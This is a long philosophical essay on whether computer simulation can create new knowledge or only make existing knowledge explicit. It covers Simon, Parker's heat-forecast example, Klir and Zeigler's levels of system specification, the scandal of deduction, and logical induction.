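# Whether Simulation Can Increase Knowledge or Only Make Existing Knowledge Explicit

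## Models, simulations and the senses of new knowledge

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a model of a system behaves. Scientists first used such programs in meteorology and nuclear physics directly after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and they now use them in fields as different as astrophysics, epidemiology and economics. This success is puzzling because the program computes what follows from the model and the numbers its users supply, without observing the system itself. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first edition 1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) asked how a simulation can ever tell us anything that we do not already know.

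Simon remarked that people who ask whether simulation can increase knowledge usually mean that it can't. He thought their doubt was closely related to two common claims about computers, that a simulation is no better than the assumptions behind it and that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do. Simon accepted both claims but still held that people can learn new things from simulation.

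His first reply, which he called the obvious one, is that someone can hold correct premises and find it very difficult to discover what they imply. "All correct reasoning is a grand system of tautologies," he wrote, a tautology being a statement that is true by its form alone. But only God, he added, can make direct use of that fact. Everyone else has to tease out the consequences slowly and with mistakes. A schoolbook case has the same shape. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 leave only one possibility, x = 7 and y = 3, yet a pupil who has read both equations may not know it until she has done the algebra. Simon's own example was the weather. Physicists know the equations that govern air locally, and what they cannot do unaided is work out how vast numbers of variables interact from a complicated starting state. The computer, on his account, does the pupil's job on a much larger scale.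 He saw the same situation in engineering, where designers often know the laws that each component obeys and struggle to predict the assembled machine. (He had a subtler reply for systems whose laws nobody knows well.)

Simon himself gave an example that shows a limit of the obvious reply. After the Second World War, the economist A. W. Phillips built the Moniac, a hydraulic machine that simulated a Keynesian economy. Simon thought it was useful for teaching, but that economists could learn nothing from it that they could not readily extract from simple mathematical versions of the same theory. So a simulation that is faithful to its model may still be uninformative if its users have an easier way to reach the same conclusions. How much they can learn from it depends partly on what they already know and how far they can calculate without it.

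### What a simulation consists of

A weather forecast illustrates the main parts of a simulation. The *target system* is the real or imagined thing that the simulation's users want to learn about, here the atmosphere over some region during the next few days. The *model* is a simplified description of the target system. A weather model consists of equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, along with cruder rules for processes such as cloud formation that happen on too small a scale to compute directly.

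*Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts* (Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim, 2000), a chapter from a standard textbook on simulation, distinguishes a system's structure from its behaviour. A system's *structure* consists of its parts, the states they can be in, and the rules by which inputs turn one state into the next. Its *behaviour* is what an outside observer sees it do over time and can record as a history of inputs paired with a history of outputs. Incoming sunlight is an input to the atmosphere, and the temperatures and rainfall at weather stations are outputs. Someone who knows the structure can deduce the behaviour, for example by simulation.

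A *run* is one execution of the simulation program with given inputs. What happens during a run is easiest to see in a model far smaller than any weather model. Suppose that each hour the water in a pond moves one tenth of the way towards the temperature of the air above it. Write q(t) for the temperature of the water after t hours and x for that of the air. The rule is then

q(t+1) = 0.9 q(t) + 0.1 x.

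If the water starts at 10 °C and the air stays at 20 °C, the program computes 11, then 11.9, then 12.71, and so on for as many hours as the user wants. The rule and the state variable q are the structure, and the series of water temperatures, together with the input air temperatures, is the behaviour.

Nobody needs a computer to work out the pond's temperature. A little algebra gives q(t) = 20 − 10 × 0.9ᵗ, which yields the temperature at any hour without going through the hours before it. Mathematicians call this an analytic solution. Forecasters have no such formula for their equations, so their program has to go through the steps. The equations describe continuous change but the program moves in small jumps, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, its output only approximates what the equations imply.

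Making a weather forecast involves more than running a simulation. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, describes the procedure that a national weather office might follow. Its staff estimate the present state of the atmosphere from recent observations, start the simulation from that state, and then convert the output into claims about particular cities, often correcting for errors that the model is known to make. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, adopts the term *simulation study* to distinguish the whole inquiry from a single run. A simulation study includes building the model, programming it, checking it and interpreting the output.

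*Verification* is checking that the program's output is close enough to what the model's equations imply. *Validation* is checking that the model represents the target system well enough for the purpose at hand.

Simon's question, whether a simulation can teach us something new, is much easier to answer for a study than for a run, where most of the philosophical difficulty lies. When forecasters correct for a known bias, they use past comparisons between forecasts and thermometer readings, and those comparisons add information to the study that the equations did not contain.

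Some simulations don't use a computer. One example in Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich's *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (2010) is a scale model of San Francisco Bay, covering about an acre and a half, in which pumps imitate tides and river flows. Real water probably has properties that the builders of such a model never thought about. Programmers can rely less on properties they haven't thought about, so Simon's question is harder to answer for computer simulations.

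### Four things that "new" can mean

Parker's main example is a meteorologist she calls Sam, who helps a city decide when to warn residents about dangerous heat. Sam consults a forecasting system that a national agency built and runs. The system predicts a high of 41 °C in two days. Sam has looked up its record and knows that its two-day forecasts of his city's summer highs have almost always been right to within a few degrees. Whether the run has produced new knowledge depends on which of four things one is asking about.

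New knowledge might mean new content, something not implied by what had already been stated. By that standard, the run has produced nothing new, because the program and the estimated state of the atmosphere already determined that the output would be 41. Parker accepts that simulation models give no information about the world beyond what is implicit in their assumptions. One of her examples is a man who knows that he is 1.8 metres tall, that he weighs 75.5 kilograms, and that body mass index is weight divided by the square of height. When he works out that his index is about 23.3, he adds nothing to the content of what he knew.

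The question might instead be whether a person now has a justified belief that they did not have before. Sam clearly does. He had not seen the observations used in the run, and he lacks much of the specialist knowledge in the model, whose treatment of clouds and rain came from experts on those processes. Parker calls knowledge "genuinely new" for a person only if their prior knowledge did not already warrant it, and she counts anything that follows logically from a person's knowledge as already warranted. Sam passes even this demanding test, because the forecast did not follow from anything he knew.

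The body mass case fails that test, and so does a more serious case. Parker imagines an astrophysicist, Sarah, who wants to know whether an undiscovered planet could explain a strange regularity in the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Sarah writes down the Newtonian equations herself, programs them, and finds that a planet with certain properties would produce the regularity. She did not believe this before, but it followed from what she knew, so Parker classes it as only "psychologically new", while insisting that such knowledge can be just as valuable as the other kind. Beisbart is content with the psychological sense, in which a conclusion is new because we did not believe it before. He asks anyone who wants a stronger sense to spell it out, and Parker's test is one way to do that.

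The knowledge that goes into a large model, such as a climate model, is spread over so many specialists that perhaps none of them knows enough to warrant the results before the model is run. If so, by her test each could learn something new from a run, although an imaginary scientist who had all their knowledge and saw what followed from it would learn nothing.

In a third sense, new knowledge means new evidence about the world, such as rain collected in a gauge. A simulation run does not collect such evidence. Beisbart points out that simulating a fluid involves neither observing nor manipulating that fluid. The thermometer readings that bear on the temperature in Sam's city were taken before the program started, and the run adds none.

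Parker agrees about the readings but thinks the forecast is still evidence, of a different kind. She compares it to a pathologist's statement that a tumour is benign. The patient has not seen the tissue and could not interpret it, but the statement is good evidence that medical evidence for the diagnosis exists. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. In the same way, the output of 41 °C gives Sam evidence that the recent observations contain evidence of coming heat.

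How much should this move him? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once one fills in some numbers. Suppose that Sam starts out thinking a day of about 41 °C has a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that the system forecasts such a day 90 percent of the time when one is coming, and 1 percent of the time when one isn't. Then after seeing the forecast he should put the chance at

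(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.65.

The figures are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on the system's reliability, given here by the 90 percent and the 1 percent. Sam knows about that reliability only because people compared earlier forecasts with the weather that followed. Parker concedes that scientists often cannot make such comparisons, because the target system is remote or the conditions of interest have never occurred. She thinks it may therefore be fairly rare for scientists to gain knowledge of the world from simulation today, though weather forecasts are a plausible exception.

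Finally, one might care about understanding. Sam learns from his forecast that the city will be hot, but not why. Other uses of the same program can give more understanding. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a meteorologist who has watched a severe thunderstorm split in two and uses a simulation to find out what in the flow of air made it split. In an earlier paper, *Simulation and understanding in the study of weather and climate*, Parker (2014) argues that computers have advanced understanding in that field in several ways, including by letting scientists test physical hypotheses and experiment on models. A forecaster who already expects a heatwave might gain no new belief about Thursday's temperature from a run, but by repeating it with wetter soil, she might learn how much the dry ground contributes to the heat in the model.

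Some researchers doubt that understanding can come from simulation. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich report a finding by Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski that economists largely shun simulation because they think understanding a model consists in working through its solution oneself. On this view, an economist who leaves the solution to a computer gets the result without the understanding. That seems too strict as a general rule, given the thunderstorm, but it fits Sam's forecast, which is a true and well-supported belief that gives him no insight.

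### Two broad answers

One answer to Simon's question is that simulation only makes existing knowledge explicit. Zeigler and colleagues attribute this view to the systems theorist George Klir, for whom deriving a system's behaviour from its structure yields no really new knowledge. Parker finds a related position among philosophers who hold that simulation informs us as argument does, by helping us see what our knowledge implies, and that only observation and experiment can take us further. She cites Beisbart for this contrast. But Beisbart also assumes that scientists gain new knowledge by running simulations, and his paper sets out to explain how, so the answer depends greatly on what "new" means.

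The other answer is that simulation can increase knowledge. Simon argues that it can because real reasoners do not see all the consequences of what they believe. Parker gives the same answer for people in Sam's position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this answer to information theory, arguing that computation alone can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

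Much of this disagreement is about what a simulation's output should be compared with. Klir compares it with the description that went into the run, while Simon compares it with what a person could have worked out from that description. The two camps can therefore agree on many facts, including the claim by Joshua Epstein, who builds social simulations, that every computation has a corresponding logical deduction. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich do not dispute this correspondence, but they object that the claim leaves out the epistemic difference between a deduction that a person can carry out and one that only a machine can.

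Changing the standard would still leave some questions open. According to Beisbart, the philosopher Margaret Morrison holds that simulations can provide knowledge in the way experiments do. This claim is stronger than Simon's first reply requires. Beisbart rejects it because the computer is not the target system, and we can't draw conclusions about the target from the computer without making many assumptions about the target.

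## The claim that deriving behaviour from structure adds no knowledge

Klir's view that a run yields no really new knowledge rests on a ranking of what someone can know about a system. *Architecture of Systems Problem Solving* (Klir, 1985) bases its classification of systems on this ranking, which Zeigler and colleagues set out as four levels. In the earlier example, the water in a pond moves one tenth of the way towards the air temperature each hour. At the *source* level, an investigator has only decided what to measure and how, such as by reading a thermometer in the water and another in the air every hour. At the *data* level, she has the readings, which are 10, 11, 11.9 and 12.71 °C for the water and 20 °C throughout for the air. At the *generative* level, she has a rule that reproduces the readings, which is what most people who work with simulations mean by a model. At the *structure*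 level, she can describe the pond as components that act on one another, perhaps a surface layer and the deeper water below it, each with its own rule.

Bernard Zeigler, the textbook's first author, worked out a similar hierarchy at about the same time, in the early 1970s. He designed it for simulation, and it ranks descriptions of a system into five *levels of specification*. The systems it describes all operate over time and interact with their surroundings only through defined inputs and outputs.

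### A forest at five levels

The textbook's example is a forest struck by lightning. To set an *observation frame*, a forester chooses lightning, rain and wind as the inputs and smoke as the output, measured perhaps in grams of particles per cubic metre of air. She could also add radiated heat as a second output. Her choice of variables depends on what she wants the model for.

The *input/output behaviour* is the collection of records the forester makes within that frame. In one record, lightning strikes and smoke slowly builds up. In another, an identical strike starts a fire that soon dies. From the records alone, she knows that lightning sometimes leads to a major fire, but she can't say when it will.

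An observer who knows the *input/output function* knows how the forest's initial state affects the outcome. A lightning strike starts a major fire if the vegetation is dry but not if it is moist. Given the initial state, she can predict the single history of outputs that will follow from each history of inputs.

A *state transition* description also specifies how the inputs change the state. Suppose lightning strikes twice. In a dry forest, the first strike burns the vegetation, so the second has no effect. In a wet forest, the first strike causes no major fire but dries out the vegetation, and the second sets it alight, as the first strike did in the dry forest.

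At the highest level, *coupled components*, the forester describes the forest as a set of cells. Each cell is a patch of ground with its own state and rules, and its outputs are inputs to the neighbouring cells. Klir's scheme has no separate level for the input/output function, but Zeigler's other four levels correspond roughly to Klir's.

### Moves down and moves up

On this scheme, people who study systems face three basic kinds of problem. In *systems analysis*, they know the structure of a system, real or planned, and move down the levels to find its behaviour. Computer simulation is a form of analysis. In *systems inference*, which modellers usually call model construction, they have observations of an existing system and move up the levels to find a structure that would produce them. *Systems design* also moves up the levels, but the system doesn't exist yet, and the designer looks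 for components, often ones already on sale, that will together behave as she wants. The companies that cloned IBM's personal computers combined inference with design. They observed the original machine at length, inferred its behaviour, and then avoided the patents by designing a different structure that behaved in the same way.

When investigators move to a lower level, Zeigler and colleagues write, "we are only making explicit what is implicit in the description we already have". They call this the central idea. They concede that making something explicit can lead to insight or understanding, and that one could argue this is a form of new knowledge. But Klir, they explain, is not considering such "subjective (or modeler dependent) knowledge". In Klir's sense, a simulation adds no knowledge, although "interesting properties may come to light of which we were not aware".

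That passage is from the second edition of the textbook, published in 2000. A third edition came out in 2018, and *Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS* (Zeigler, 2019) reviews its opening chapters. The review repeats the account of the levels and of the three kinds of problem almost word for word, but it omits the sentences about new knowledge. This is weak evidence that Zeigler had given up the claim, since a review of a few pages has to omit a lot. He certainly hadn't given up the hierarchy, which he worked to unify with another of the field's basic concepts in *Extending the Hierarchy of System Specifications and Morphisms with SES Abstraction* (Zeigler, 2022). In any case, the main support for the claim is mathematical and doesn't depend on whether he still held it.

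### Two machines with the same outputs

Every description above the lowest level determines exactly one description at the level below. A structure, with its possible starting states, therefore produces one body of behaviour. But the function from structures to behaviour is usually not one-to-one, so two different structures can produce the same behaviour. Zeigler and colleagues give this as the underlying reason why it is much harder to move up the levels than down.

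A very small example shows both directions. Imagine a box containing a single cell that holds either 0 or 1 and flips at every step:

q(t+1) = 1 − q(t).

The observer outside the box sees the value of q. If the cell starts at 0, the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If it starts at 1, they are 1, 0, 1, 0.

Now imagine a second box with two cells, a and b, which copy each other at every step:

a(t+1) = b(t), b(t+1) = a(t).

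The observer sees only a, and whoever sets up the box always gives the two cells unequal values. The cells swap values at each step, so if a starts at 0 and b at 1, the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1. With the opposite start, the outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0.

Anyone who has a description of either box's structure can work out its outputs with a pencil. But both boxes produce exactly the same outputs, so someone who has only the outputs cannot work out which structure produced them.

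The states of the two boxes also correspond. The state "a is 0, b is 1" in one box corresponds to q = 0 in the other, and "a is 1, b is 0" corresponds to q = 1. Whenever one box moves to its next state, the other moves to the corresponding state, and their outputs agree at each step. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism. An observer who knew every state and transition, but not what the states consisted of, therefore could not tell whether the box held one cell or two, because that difference appears only at the level of coupled components.

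Zeigler (1976), in *The Hierarchy of System Specifications and the Problem of Structural Inference*, asked whether anyone could establish that a model represents the true mechanism behind some behaviour, even by comparing an infinite amount of data. An observer who keeps to the original frame cannot do so for these two boxes, because both alternate for ever. She would have to widen the frame. If she could set both cells of the second box to 0, for instance, she would see 0, 0, 0, 0, which the flipping cell can never produce. Or she could open the box and count the cells. Zeigler's 2019 review uses a case in which looking inside is much harder, a person in conversation. The behaviour is the words that go in and come out, and the structure is a network of neurons that interact by electrical spikes, whose wiring nobody would expect to recover from a transcript.

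Real investigators have finite data, which leave even more open. The pond's four readings fit the one-tenth rule. They also fit this formula exactly:

q(t) = 10 + t − t(t − 1)/20 + t(t − 1)(t − 2)/600.

After four hours the rule and the formula differ by a thousandth of a degree. By twenty hours, though, the rule gives about 18.8 °C and the formula gives 22.4 °C, which would make the pond warmer than the air heating it. More readings would show that the formula is wrong, but an investigator who knew a little physics would never have considered it.

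*A systems theoretical perspective on data-driven modeling and simulation* (Huang, Seck and Verbraeck, 2014) argues that this is how modellers generally climb the levels. Modellers can get a generative model from data alone, for example by fitting a regression, but in practice they rely heavily on experts and often take their knowledge of one system from another. Huang, Seck and Verbraeck worked on simulations of Dutch light-rail networks. Someone who wants to know how the tracks connect doesn't have to infer it from the movements of the trams, because the engineers who planned the network left design documents. Those documents are the output of a different system, the design process. They are only data about that process, but they provide knowledge of the railway's structure. The information that decides between the candidate structures therefore comes from outside the railway's observed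 behaviour.

Deriving behaviour from structure is trivial for the two boxes, but not always. *Epistemology of Modeling and Simulation* (Tolk, Diallo and colleagues, 2013) points out that computer simulations are subject to all the limits on what computers can compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The paper lists further questions of this kind, including whether two specifications deliver the same functionality. A few lines of algebra answer that question for our two boxes, but no general method answers it for every pair of programs. So a structure can fully determine facts about behaviour that no one method can always extract, and someone who has the description may not have access to every fact implicit in it.

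### Content and knowledge

As a claim about content, Klir's principle is correct. If a description is complete, including the starting state and the inputs, anything that follows from it rules out only possibilities that the description already ruled out. Zeigler's *Components of a Theory of Modeling and Simulation* gives the example of a falling body, whose height at each moment has to be calculated from Newton's laws because the laws don't state it. If a stone is dropped from 45 metres, and we ignore air resistance and round the acceleration of gravity to 10 metres per second squared, its height in metres after t seconds is 45 − 5t², so it lands after three seconds. The description doesn't state the landing time, but if the description is true, the stone must land after three seconds.

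Deriving behaviour from structure often loses content as well. A person who writes down the outputs of the two-cell box and then forgets how it works knows less than she did before.

The principle is harder to accept as a claim about knowledge, and the first problem is with the moves up. Zeigler and colleagues write that when we select one of the higher descriptions that fit a lower one, we gain knowledge we didn't have. But an investigator who selects the wrong formula for the pond ends up with a more specific but false description. Another who tosses a coin to decide between one cell and two may well be right, but she wouldn't know that she was. Moving up always adds content, but it adds knowledge only when the investigator has good grounds for her choice, such as the physics of heat or a set of design documents. Moving down adds no content but is much safer, because whatever follows from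 a true description is also true.

So Klir's levels seem to measure how much a description specifies, regardless of who holds it or how well they can support it. This would fit his view in *Systems Knowledge* (2001) that systems science investigates certain types of system and not "objects of reality". A type of system has its behaviour whether or not anybody has worked it out, just as an equation has its solutions.

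This becomes a claim about people only if we add the assumption that whoever has a description already knows everything that follows from it, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. Klir doesn't need this assumption because he compares only descriptions. He can therefore agree that modellers learn things from their simulations. The only problem is the wording, since "no new knowledge" sounds like a denial that they do.

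The word "subjective" is also unfortunate. Whether a forester knows that a second strike would burn a wet forest is a fact about her that a colleague could check by asking. It varies between foresters, as height does, but it isn't a matter of opinion.

Zeigler's own theory accounts for some of what Klir leaves out. In the 2019 review, Zeigler defines a simulator as anything that can carry out a model's instructions, whether a processor, a network of processors or a human mind. He measures a model's complexity by the resources a particular simulator needs to execute it correctly. Deriving behaviour from structure therefore takes resources, and the amount depends on the simulator. If two modellers have the same description, but one has a laptop and the other a supercomputer, they know exactly the same things by Klir's standard, although only one of them may be able to find out what the model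 will do.

Modellers also use runs to find simpler descriptions. Someone who runs the two-cell model from unequal starts will soon notice that the output just flips, and she can then replace the two cells with one. Zeigler calls the original the base model and the replacement the lumped model, and he regards successful modelling as valid simplification. Tolk and colleagues go further and say that people who draw new insights from simulation data are creating a new theory. By Klir's standard, such a theory contains nothing new about the model, since the rule for two cells already implied that the output would flip. But suppose a model has ten thousand cells, and a modeller discovers that three variables can reproduce every output she cares about. She has found something she could not have learned just by reading the rules, and she can now do the same work on a much smaller computer.

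### Comparing runs with records

Everything so far concerns runs by themselves. A simulation study usually includes comparisons with observations, and these change the direction of travel.

Suppose our forester doesn't know whether a lightning strike that fails to set a wet forest alight dries the vegetation out. She writes two models that differ only on this point. When she runs them with a single strike, both predict a major fire if the forest starts dry and none if it starts wet. When she runs them with two strikes on a wet forest, the model with drying predicts a major fire after the second strike and the model without drying predicts none. Each run has made explicit what one of her models implies, but she has still learned nothing about the real forest.

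She then goes to the records and finds a wet forest that lightning struck twice and that burned after the second strike. This counts against the model without drying. She has used a record of behaviour to form a view about how the state of the forest changes, which the models and the runs could not have given her without that record. The runs helped by showing her which records to look for. She could have managed without a computer for two models this simple, but probably not for a model with a thousand interacting cells.

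A study like this is an inference that includes two analyses. Testing a candidate structure against data requires working out what behaviour it implies, so the inference depends on the analysis. Klir's principle applies to each run but not to the study as a whole, because the record was not implicit in either model.

The forester should still be careful in her conclusions. Sun or wind might have dried the vegetation between the two strikes, and a model with that mechanism would fit the record just as well. Zeigler made the general point in 1976 that a test compares the model's behaviour with the system's, so it cannot directly validate the model's description of how the system works. His later terms for a model's validity follow the levels. A model has replicative validity if it reproduces the system's observed behaviour within an acceptable tolerance, and predictive validity if it can also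 predict behaviour not yet observed. It has structural validity only if it makes its transitions in the same way as the system does, step by step and component by component. A one-cell model of the two-cell box would always predict the box's outputs perfectly, but it would lack structural validity because it has the wrong number of cells.

Tolk and colleagues describe simulations as executable hypotheses and validation as a way of testing them, which is a fair account of what the forester did. Following the simulation researcher Robert Sargent, they also say that modellers validate against a theory of the target system and never against "the real thing". They propose that where the theory exists in a formal language, modellers could use theorems of mathematical logic to prove that a simulation is valid. Such a proof would show that two descriptions agree. By Klir's standard, it would only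 make explicit what people had already written down, and if the theory were wrong, they would be no better informed about the forest. Theory does shape what the forester records, beginning with her decision to measure smoke and not heat. But it didn't settle in advance whether the forest would burn after the second strike, so she could learn something from the record.

The output of one simulation can serve as recorded data in another study. Huang and colleagues allow modellers to use simulated data from other models as a source, provided that someone has validated the results. For example, a forester might feed a week of hourly winds from a weather model into her model of a fire. The weather simulation added nothing to the meteorologists' description of the atmosphere, but the winds are new data for the forester because her description of the forest didn't include any.

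## Whether an implied conclusion can be new knowledge

Klir's claim about simulation resembles a much older puzzle about deduction, which the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated in a 1934 logic textbook. An inference is invalid if its premises don't already contain its conclusion, but if they do, the conclusion isn't new and the inference seems useless. So it seems that no inference can be both valid and useful, although mathematicians appear to learn things by deduction every day.

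D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, traces the usual reply to the logical empiricists, who held that only experience can add to our information about the world. One of them, Carl Hempel, argued in 1945 that a person who deduces "this figure is a triangle" from "this figure is a right triangle" just repeats part of the premise. He thought all deduction worked like this. Pythagoras' theorem was therefore nothing objectively new to someone who had the axioms of geometry, though it could be "psychologically new" to a person who hadn't noticed that they implied it. (Parker uses the same phrase for what her astrophysicist learns from a simulation.)

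The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka found this reply hard to believe. He wrote that if Hempel was right, logicians and mathematicians spend their careers on a sort of therapy, clearing the mental blocks that stop people from seeing what is already in front of them. He called the lack of a better answer the "scandal of deduction".

### Why logical truths carry no information

In the early 1950s, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel turned the empiricist view into a mathematical theory. Its basic idea, as D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, explain, is that a statement is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. If Pr(P) is the probability of a statement P before any evidence comes in, its information can be measured in two ways:

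CONT(P) = 1 − Pr(P)

INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

The second measure, INF, is in bits. Suppose two sentences, p and q, can each be true or false, and the four combinations are equally likely. "p and q" rules out three of the four, so its CONT is 0.75 and its INF is 2 bits. "p or q" rules out only the case where both are false, so its CONT is 0.25 and its INF is about 0.42 bits. "p or not p" rules out nothing, so it scores zero on both measures, as does every other logical truth, including theorems that took centuries to prove.

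A conclusion Q follows from a premise P exactly when "if P then Q" is a logical truth. In that case, P rules out every possibility that Q rules out. For example, "p and q" excludes three cases, including the only one that "p or q" excludes. On this theory a valid inference can never add information, and in this sense Klir is right about content. The theory also implies that a contradiction, which rules out every possibility, carries more information than any other statement. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this odd result, remarking that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

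Blaming our notation does not save the theory. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection what follows from what. Truth tables come close to this for propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), because they list every combination of true and false and show which ones each sentence excludes. But they grow from four rows for two sentences to more than a billion for thirty. For first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", no mechanical method can determine in every case what follows from what. Hintikka therefore thought the standard measure of information was close to absurd, since people want such a measure partly to review what they know, and nobody has a general way to calculate this one.

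Hintikka proposed two measures in its place. *Depth information* is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's quantity, which deduction never increases. *Surface information* can always be calculated, and deduction can increase it. To define it, Hintikka listed the kinds of world that can be described by considering only a limited number of individuals at a time. Some of these descriptions are inconsistent in ways that appear only when a reasoner considers more individuals. She can then rule those descriptions out, which increases her surface information. Inferring "everyone has a grandmother" from "everyone has a mother" is a simple example, because the reasoner has to consider a third person, the mother's mother, when the premise relates only two.

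Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The scandal of deduction*, criticised this proposal at length. D'Agostino and Floridi take up the complaint that it covers too little. It applies only to some inferences about relations between individuals, such as being someone's mother. It doesn't count inferences about simple properties as informative, or any inference in propositional logic, where surface and depth information coincide. Hintikka accepted the last point because he thought that having a mechanical test for validity showed propositional logic to be uninformative. That seems wrong for a reasoner with limited capacity who has to fill in a truth table with a billion rows.

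### Suppositions that the premises do not supply

D'Agostino and Floridi keep Hintikka's idea of degrees of depth but ask what a reasoner can work out in practice. They start from a theorem Stephen Cook proved in 1971, which implies that a fast general test for propositional logical truths would also yield fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. A method is "fast" if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Like most computer scientists, they assume that no such test exists. If they are right, some premises have consequences that nobody could extract in any reasonable time, even in the simplest part of logic.

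Their own account looks at what a reasoner has to suppose on the way to the conclusion. The forest from the last section provides an example. Let p be "the forest starts dry", q "the forest starts wet", and r "the forest has burned after two lightning strikes". The forester knows three things:

- p or q
- if p then r
- if q then r

She wants to infer r, but none of the simple rules helps. She could infer q from the first premise if she knew that p was false, r from the second if she knew that p was true, or r from the third if she knew that q was true, but she knows none of these things.

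So she first supposes that p is true, and r follows from the second premise. She then supposes that p is false, and q follows from the first premise and r from the third. She gets r either way, so she can drop both suppositions and assert r. D'Agostino and Floridi call what she supposed *virtual information*, because the premises contained neither "p is true" nor "p is false" and she keeps neither at the end. They count an inference as informative if it can't be made without virtual information.

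If she had known "p or q" and "not p", she could have inferred q at once. D'Agostino and Floridi place such inferences at depth 0 and compare them to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the digits already on the grid determine the next one. The forest inference is at depth 1 because it needs one layer of supposition. Deeper inferences need suppositions within suppositions. A computer can test whether an inference is valid at depth k in a time that grows at most as n to the power 2k + 2, where n is the total length of the premises and conclusion. Doubling the length raises this limit fourfold at depth 0 and sixteenfold at depth 1. With no restriction on depth, the system becomes ordinary propositional logic, and the limit becomes exponential.

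This gives an objective sense in which some deductions are informative, and it covers the cases that Hintikka left out. But depth doesn't match how difficult people find a deduction. Almost anyone can make the depth-1 inference that the forest will burn. D'Agostino and Floridi also work through a depth-0 deduction, with seven premises and eleven further steps, that most people would need to write down.

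The account also has the awkward consequence that a single run of a deterministic model can be uninformative even if it has a million steps. If the model has a finite number of states, and its starting state and inputs are known, each state forces the next. Someone who writes out the model's rules once for every step can then deduce the final state without supposing anything, so the run is at depth 0. She needs suppositions when she doesn't know whether the forest starts dry or wet and runs the model once from each state to see whether it burns in both cases. So the account agrees with Klir about the single run but disagrees with him about some conclusions from several runs. I would put less weight on its conclusion about the single run, because a million forced steps may be easy for a computer but far more than any person could follow with a pencil.

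### Probability without logical omniscience

D'Agostino describes the scandal of deduction and the problem of logical omniscience as two aspects of one problem. If a conclusion adds no information to its premises, anyone who has the information in the premises must already have the information in the conclusion. The same assumption is built into ordinary probability theory, where it causes more serious problems.

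Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running but not what the output will be. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two possible reasons. The input might depend on a coin toss she didn't see, in which case no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. Or she might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it, in which case she can find the answer by reasoning alone. The user of a simulation is often in the second position.

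Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, she must be equally sure of that.

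Defenders of the rules usually argue that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can guarantee such a loss by knowing just one logical fact that the customer doesn't. If she pays ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar when the digit is a 7, and it isn't, she loses the ten cents in every possible world. The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded that the standard is implausibly strong, since only a logically omniscient person could meet it.

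The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. He later used the name *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess program that can't follow a game to its end stops after some number of moves, estimates who is winning in each position it has reached, and works back from those estimates. A deeper search may change its assessment of the original position, although that position is the same. A passage on the Chessprogramming wiki extends the idea to theorems, with "superficial probabilities" at the points where the search for a proof stops.

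Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* also weakened the standard. On proposals like his, a person need not treat B as at least as probable as A until she learns that A implies B. This permits her ignorance but, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, leaves open what probabilities she should have before she finds the proof.

"Logical Induction", a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Meanwhile, traders buy and sell based on each day's prices, using fixed strategies that a computer can calculate reasonably fast. A trader *exploits* the market if its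 possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*. This applies the Dutch book standard only to bookmakers with limited computing power.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave an algorithm for one. They also proved that a reasoner that meets this one standard has many good properties. For example, its prices settle down, because if the price of a share kept falling to 40 cents and rising to 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining 20 cents each time. In the limit, the prices obey the rules of probability, and every theorem is priced at 1.

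The most relevant guarantee for simulation is that a logical inductor can learn patterns before it can check the individual cases. If a fast procedure generates a series of true mathematical statements, the inductor comes to give each new statement a probability near 1 by the time the procedure produces it, even if the proof won't arrive until much later. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor learns to expect this without first running the program on each input. If the late digits of π follow no pattern that the inductor can find in time, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent.

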